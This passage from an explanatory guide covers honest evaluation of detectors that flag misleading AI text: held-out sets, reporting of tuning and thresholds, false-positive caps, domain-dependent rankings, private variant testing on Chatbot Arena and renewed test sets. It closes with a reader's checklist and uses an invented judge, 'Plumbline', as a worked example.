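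Sets published by others need the same care. EleutherAI compared its methods on a collection that includes examples from *Did you lie?*, so those examples are no longer held out for its detectors, although they could be for someone else's. A published set may also end up in the training data of new language models, so a judge built on one of those models might have been trained on the answers.

After a set has been used, the makers can add it to the main suite and collect a new one for the next test. The wider range of sources in the main suite makes it harder to tune a detector to the patterns of any one source. A team that expects to release four versions of its detector could set aside four sources at the start and test each release on a new one.

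## Reporting results so that a reader can see the tuning

Readers of a detector's published score can't know how many prompts its makers tried, which texts they read while improving it, or whether they changed it after a disappointing test, unless the makers report these things. A recall of 0.90 could come from a single run on texts the makers had never seen or from the best of 50 runs on texts they already knew.

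*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a good starting point for such a report. It is a 32-item checklist for scientific studies that use a machine learning model's performance as evidence. Authors who follow it describe every model they trained, how they chose the one they report, how they tuned its settings, and why their baselines are appropriate. They also report the number of samples in each class, their reasons for excluding any data, estimates of uncertainty, and the contexts in which they do not expect their findings to hold.

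Many authors leave these details out, even though they sound like things any careful author would mention. Kapoor and colleagues cite a review of 100 neuropsychiatry studies that claimed to predict patients' outcomes. In 45 of them, the only evidence was how well the model fitted the data used to build it.

Promises to provide details later are rarely kept. Of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors said they would share their data on request, 1,669 had authors who did not share it when asked. Asking for details at submission seems to work better. In 2018, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, came with code and data. After the organisers introduced a checklist the next year, more than three quarters did, although other pressures to share code may have contributed.

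*REFORMS* has no separate item for the date the developers stopped changing the detector, or for whether the people who wrote the test texts had seen the detector. Both matter a great deal when people write the test by hand.

### A filled-in report

Suppose a team reports on Plumbline, an invented judge that covers three failure categories and gives a separate verdict on each.

| What to state | Plumbline's entry | Error that the entry can expose |
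|---|---|---|
| Texts used for tuning | The main suite: 50 pairs in each category, all read by the team | A main-suite score presented as a test result |
| Variants tried | 64 prompts; the team kept the one with the best F1 on the main suite | A score that owes much to luck |
| Threshold | One for each category, set on the main suite | A threshold fitted to the test texts |
| Freeze | Final version saved on 2 March; held-out texts opened on 9 March and run once | Changes made after a look at the test |
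| Writers of the held-out texts | Two outside editors who had not seen the detector or its mistakes | Texts that happen to suit the detector, or that target its known weaknesses |
| Texts removed | Four held-out pairs with disputed labels, before any run | Hard texts dropped because the detector failed on them |
| Results for each category | Counts and 95 percent intervals, in the next table | A weak category hidden in an average, or a score from very few texts |
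| Ordinary honest texts | At least one flag on 48 of 600 | Precision that holds only where half the texts mislead |
| Untuned baseline | A one-sentence prompt, written before the first run and never changed | An easy test mistaken for a good detector |

The count of variants should include those the team abandoned and those a program generated. To show that it froze the prompt and thresholds, the team can publish a hash of them before opening the held-out texts. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing the file almost certainly changes the hash, so readers can later confirm which version the team tested. The report should also give the exact version of the underlying model and the date of the run because, as Kapoor and colleagues warn, proprietary models can change without adequate notice.

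The table below gives the results for Plumbline, with 95 percent Wilson intervals in brackets. Each row covers one category's pairs and counts only flags for that category.

| Category | Main suite: recall | Main suite: honest twins flagged | Held-out: recall | Held-out: honest twins flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source | 49 of 50 = 0.98 (0.90–1.00) | 1 of 50 | 52 of 60 = 0.87 (0.76–0.93) | 3 of 60 |
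| Misleading omission | 41 of 50 = 0.82 (0.69–0.90) | 4 of 50 | 21 of 60 = 0.35 (0.24–0.48) | 8 of 60 |
| False certainty | 45 of 50 = 0.90 (0.79–0.96) | 2 of 50 | 39 of 60 = 0.65 (0.52–0.76) | 9 of 60 |
| All | 135 of 150 = 0.90 | 7 of 150 | 112 of 180 = 0.62 | 20 of 180 |

The team also reports balanced accuracy for Plumbline and the baseline:

| Category | Main suite: Plumbline | Main suite: baseline | Held-out: Plumbline | Held-out: baseline |
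|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Misleading omission | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| False certainty | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The baseline scored almost the same on both sets, so the held-out texts were probably not much harder. Plumbline still beats the baseline by nine points on fabricated sources. On the other two categories its lead has shrunk to one or two points, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 60 pairs.

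If 5 percent of the texts in real use were misleading, with the three failures equally common, only about three in ten of Plumbline's alarms would be correct, judging by its held-out recall and its flags on ordinary honest texts. Yet from the same data the team could accurately write that "Plumbline detects misleading AI text with 95 percent precision and 90 percent recall," because on the main suite it flagged 135 of 150 misleading texts, and 135 of its 142 flags were correct. The team could also accurately add that outside editors had confirmed the precision, since 52 of Plumbline's 55 flags on the editors' fabricated-source pairs were correct.

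### Capping the false positive rate

A report that gives results at only one threshold is of limited use to readers who can tolerate more or fewer false alarms than the detector's makers. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) criticises published accuracy claims for using a single threshold and for often relying on private data. The study covers detectors that judge whether AI wrote a text, not whether it misleads, but the trade-off between misses and false alarms is the same.

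They collected 1,992 human-written passages in six genres, from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four language models each write a counterpart to every passage. To compare detectors, they propose what they call a policy cap:

1. The user decides on the highest false positive rate they can accept, such as 0.5 percent.
2. They run the detector on texts that should not be flagged, here the human-written ones, and raise the threshold until the share it flags is within the cap.
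3. They compare detectors by the share of AI-written texts each one misses at its own threshold.

A cap of 0.5 percent means the same for every detector, whereas a threshold of 0.9 doesn't, because each detector has its own scale. These are the shares of passages by Claude Opus 4 that each detector missed:

| Detector | Missed at a 0.5% cap | Missed at a 1% cap | Missed at a 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
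| Pangram | 0.35% | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| OriginalityAI | 23.0% | 13.7% | 0.8% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 99.7% | 99.5% | 96.8% |

GPTZero's false positive rate was 0.71 percent at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so about 14 human passages must have had scores near the top of the scale. The only way to bring the rate below 0.5 percent was to flag nothing. Someone who can accept a rate of 1 percent might reasonably buy GPTZero, but someone who needs 0.5 percent should not.

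Checking whether a detector meets a false-positive cap requires enough honest texts. The strictest cap in the study was 0.01 percent, but one flagged passage out of 1,992 is already 0.05 percent, so the corpus is too small to test whether a detector meets that cap. Even at 0.5 percent, ten flagged passages give an interval from about 0.3 to 0.9 percent. Users who need to be confident of staying within a cap should choose a threshold at which the upper end of the interval is below the cap, and then check that threshold on fresh honest texts.

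Jabarian and Imas set their thresholds on the test corpus itself, and for their main results they chose a separate threshold for each genre to let every detector perform at its best. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. OriginalityAI missed 37 percent of the passages by Claude Opus 4 with a single threshold of 0.5, but less than 5 percent in every genre with a threshold fitted to each genre. The lower figure fairly describes how well its scores separate human from AI text, but users can achieve it only if they know the genre and have labelled texts on which to set the threshold.

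### Rankings that depend on the domain and the metric

Makers can also choose a favourable metric or subject area after seeing the results. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the scope for doing so is large. It reports tests of 14 detectors of AI-written text on 32,000 texts, half of them human-written, drawn equally from scientific abstracts, short stories, news and Yelp reviews. The table gives four detectors' scores, with their rank among the 14 in brackets.

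| Detector | AUROC, all texts | F1, all texts | AUROC, abstracts | AUROC, Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.742 (1) | 0.626 (14) | 0.722 (8) | 0.583 (3) |
| LogRank | 0.621 (4) | 0.703 (1) | 0.809 (4) | 0.552 (6) |
| Rank | 0.614 (5) | 0.680 (4) | 0.876 (1) | 0.511 (10) |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.421 (14) | 0.665 (8) | 0.335 (14) | 0.465 (13) |

DetectGPT is the best of the 14 detectors by AUROC but the worst by F1. Rank leads on scientific abstracts but is close to guessing on Yelp reviews. RoBERTa-Large had the highest F1 on news (0.666) and Yelp reviews (0.669), but its accuracy was only 0.504 and 0.517, respectively. A detector that flagged every text would get about the same F1 scores, and RoBERTa-Large apparently came close to doing that.

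Zhao and colleagues go beyond such totals with item response theory, a method from educational testing. They treat the texts as exam questions and the detectors as candidates. In its simplest form, the model is:

chance of a correct verdict = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the detector's ability, b is the difficulty of the text, and a is how sharply the text separates strong detectors from weak ones. A detector whose ability equals a text's difficulty has an even chance of classifying it correctly. Because detectors rely on different signals, Zhao and colleagues gave each detector five abilities instead of one.

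Their estimates still depend on tuning. The method needs right-or-wrong verdicts, so they gave each detector the threshold that worked best on the benchmark itself. DetectGPT ranked the texts best but scored lowest on the ability that accounts for most of the variation. That ability therefore seems to reflect the choice of threshold as well as how well a detector ranks texts.

They also picked out 2,088 texts, 6.5 percent of the total, that largely preserve the differences between the 14 detectors. A smaller test would take less work to run and to check by hand. But they selected the texts using these detectors' verdicts, so the subset has not yet been shown to work for other detectors.

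Detector makers should therefore name the main metric and the domains before looking at the test data, then report that metric for every named domain. A table of results by domain also helps readers whose own texts resemble one domain more than the others.

### Variants that stay private

A report can list every result for the published detector and still leave out other versions its developers tested but didn't publish. The best-documented dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, uses the votes to score and publicly rank the models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released its Llama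 4 models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment to see how much a company could gain by testing several variants and publishing the best score. It entered two identical copies of one model on LMArena under different names. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is only noise. That is right, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores gains from the noise. With intervals of about ±21 points, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good and independent variants would score about 20 points too high on average.

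Real variants differ in quality, so part of any gain from choosing among them is genuine. According to The Decoder, LMArena defends private testing as a legitimate way to find the version that people prefer. Choosing a model this way is reasonable as long as the published score comes from votes cast after the choice. How much private testing inflated actual scores is unclear. Singh and colleagues report that their simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place, and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, which is hard to reconcile. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose.

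"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that LMArena permanently publish the score of every submitted model variant and limit how many each company can test at once, for example to three. LMArena says that any company may submit as many as it likes while there is capacity. That makes the opportunity more equal, but readers still can't see how many scores a company discarded.

A detector's seller could commission four outside evaluations and publish only one. A report that cites an outside evaluation should therefore state how many the seller commissioned, including any it stopped early.

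### Public, private and renewed test sets

All of this would be easier to check if every test set were public, but makers could then tune on it. Even without the test texts, they can raise their scores by training on similar ones. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Chatbot Arena data, keeping the total amount of training fixed. As the Arena share rose from 0 to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark with similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks.

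| Test set | Can outsiders check the texts and labels? | Can makers tune on it? | Further weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes, even unintentionally, if a model's training data include it | Scores become less informative with age |
| Private | No | Only through the scores they receive, unless the texts leak | Readers have to trust whoever holds it |
| Renewed | Yes, once a round is over | Not on the current round | Rounds can differ in difficulty, and each one costs work |

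Private texts can leak through use. Singh and colleagues point out that companies that serve their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt their models receive there. Likewise, testing a judge that runs on a company's servers gives that company a copy of the texts, though not the labels, so only the first run is certain to use texts the company has never seen.

Renewal deals with this by using each set once. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes ArxivRoll, a system that makes a new private test for language models every six months. A program takes passages from recent research papers and sets three kinds of task: putting shuffled sentences in order, filling gaps with the right sentences, and choosing the correct continuation. After the evaluation, the researchers publish the test and mark it as expired. When they generated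 one set 32 times from the same papers, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy was less than one point, so the program's random choices made little difference.

They also propose a score for how far a model's public results overstate its ability. For a public and a private test in the same subject, its main part is:

2 × (public score − private score) / (public score + private score)

A model that scores 60 percent on the public test and 40 percent on the private one gets 2 × 20 / 100 = 0.40. Liang and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign of cheating or overfitting. But the public and private tests contain different kinds of tasks, so the gap also depends on how hard each kind is.

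Scores can also depend on technical details. Phi-4-Reasoning, a model built for lengthy reasoning, scored about 2 percent on the sentence-ordering task, where guessing among four options would score 25 percent. The researchers limited answers to 50 tokens (short pieces of text), which probably cut the model off before it reached an answer. Comparing this result with the model's public scores would have suggested cheating.

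Outsiders can notice this problem because the researchers published their settings. The main objection to private tests is that outsiders can't see the texts, so they can't find wrong labels, stylistic giveaways or unfair time limits. Such flaws can make a private score wrong even when the detector wasn't tuned to the test.

One option is to give the test to a third party with no stake in the result. The third party runs the frozen detector, lets outside auditors inspect the texts under a confidentiality agreement, and publishes every score. Jabarian and Imas similarly call for regular public audits of detectors, like the stress tests that regulators apply to banks. The third party also needs to publish its rules, including how many attempts each team gets and what happens to withdrawn results. Chatbot Arena is not run by the companies whose models it ranks, yet its operator, LMArena, faced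 a dispute over its rules. LMArena's policy of September 2025 partly meets this need, with public code for the rankings, a partial release of the data, and a log of changes to the method.

The custodian can also release the texts after retiring the test, as ArxivRoll does. If the custodian publishes a hash of the test file beforehand, anyone can later confirm that the released texts are the ones used. Outsiders may find errors only months after people have relied on the scores, but the custodian can then correct the scores.

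Renewing a set of misleading texts would take more work than renewing ArxivRoll, because people have to check that each edited answer misleads, whereas the right order is already known when a program shuffles sentences. A practical compromise is to release a public set for development, keep a private one for the final test, and retire the private set on a fixed date. The makers of the test can publish its size, sources and style audit results from the start, since none of these reveals the texts.

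### Judging a claim of 95 percent precision and 90 percent recall

Most claims come with far less detail than Plumbline's report. When a claim leaves a question unanswered, readers should not assume the most favourable answer, though the omission is not evidence of dishonesty. The questions below start with those whose answers can make the rest irrelevant.

1. What did the test count as misleading, and what could the detector read besides the text itself? If the makers don't say, assume that the figures cover false statements only, and that they may depend on source documents you won't have.

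2. Had the makers seen results on these texts before they fixed the detector? If there is no answer, treat the figures as main-suite scores, and trust them less the more variants the makers tried.

3. On which texts did they set the threshold? If they don't say, expect a different balance of misses and false alarms on your own texts.

4. What share of the test texts was misleading? If it was half, the two figures imply a false positive rate of 4.7 percent. Precision would then be 50 percent where one text in 20 misleads, and 16 percent where one in 100 does. If nine in ten of the test texts were misleading, the same two figures would mean that the detector flags 43 percent of honest texts. Without this share or a false positive rate, the precision figure is of no use outside the test.

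5. What was the recall in each category, and on how many texts? With ten equal categories, an overall recall of 0.90 could hide one that the detector misses completely. If the report has no breakdown, assume that this could be the one you care about.

6. How did an untuned baseline do on the same texts? If nobody ran one, the test may have been so easy that a plain prompt would have scored as well.

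7. Who wrote the test texts, and how do they differ from yours? If the writers worked with the detector's makers, or the report doesn't name them, the figures apply at most to texts from that source.

8. Who can check the answers? If the test is private, look for a custodian, published rules and a release date. If it has none of these, you have only the makers' word for the figures.

If the makers can't answer the second or the fourth question, running a small test is usually quicker than arguing about the claim. You can fix the threshold first, then run the detector on about 300 honest texts from the place where you would use it and 50 misleading ones of the kind that would do the most harm there. If it flags none of the honest texts, its false positive rate there is probably below about 1 percent.
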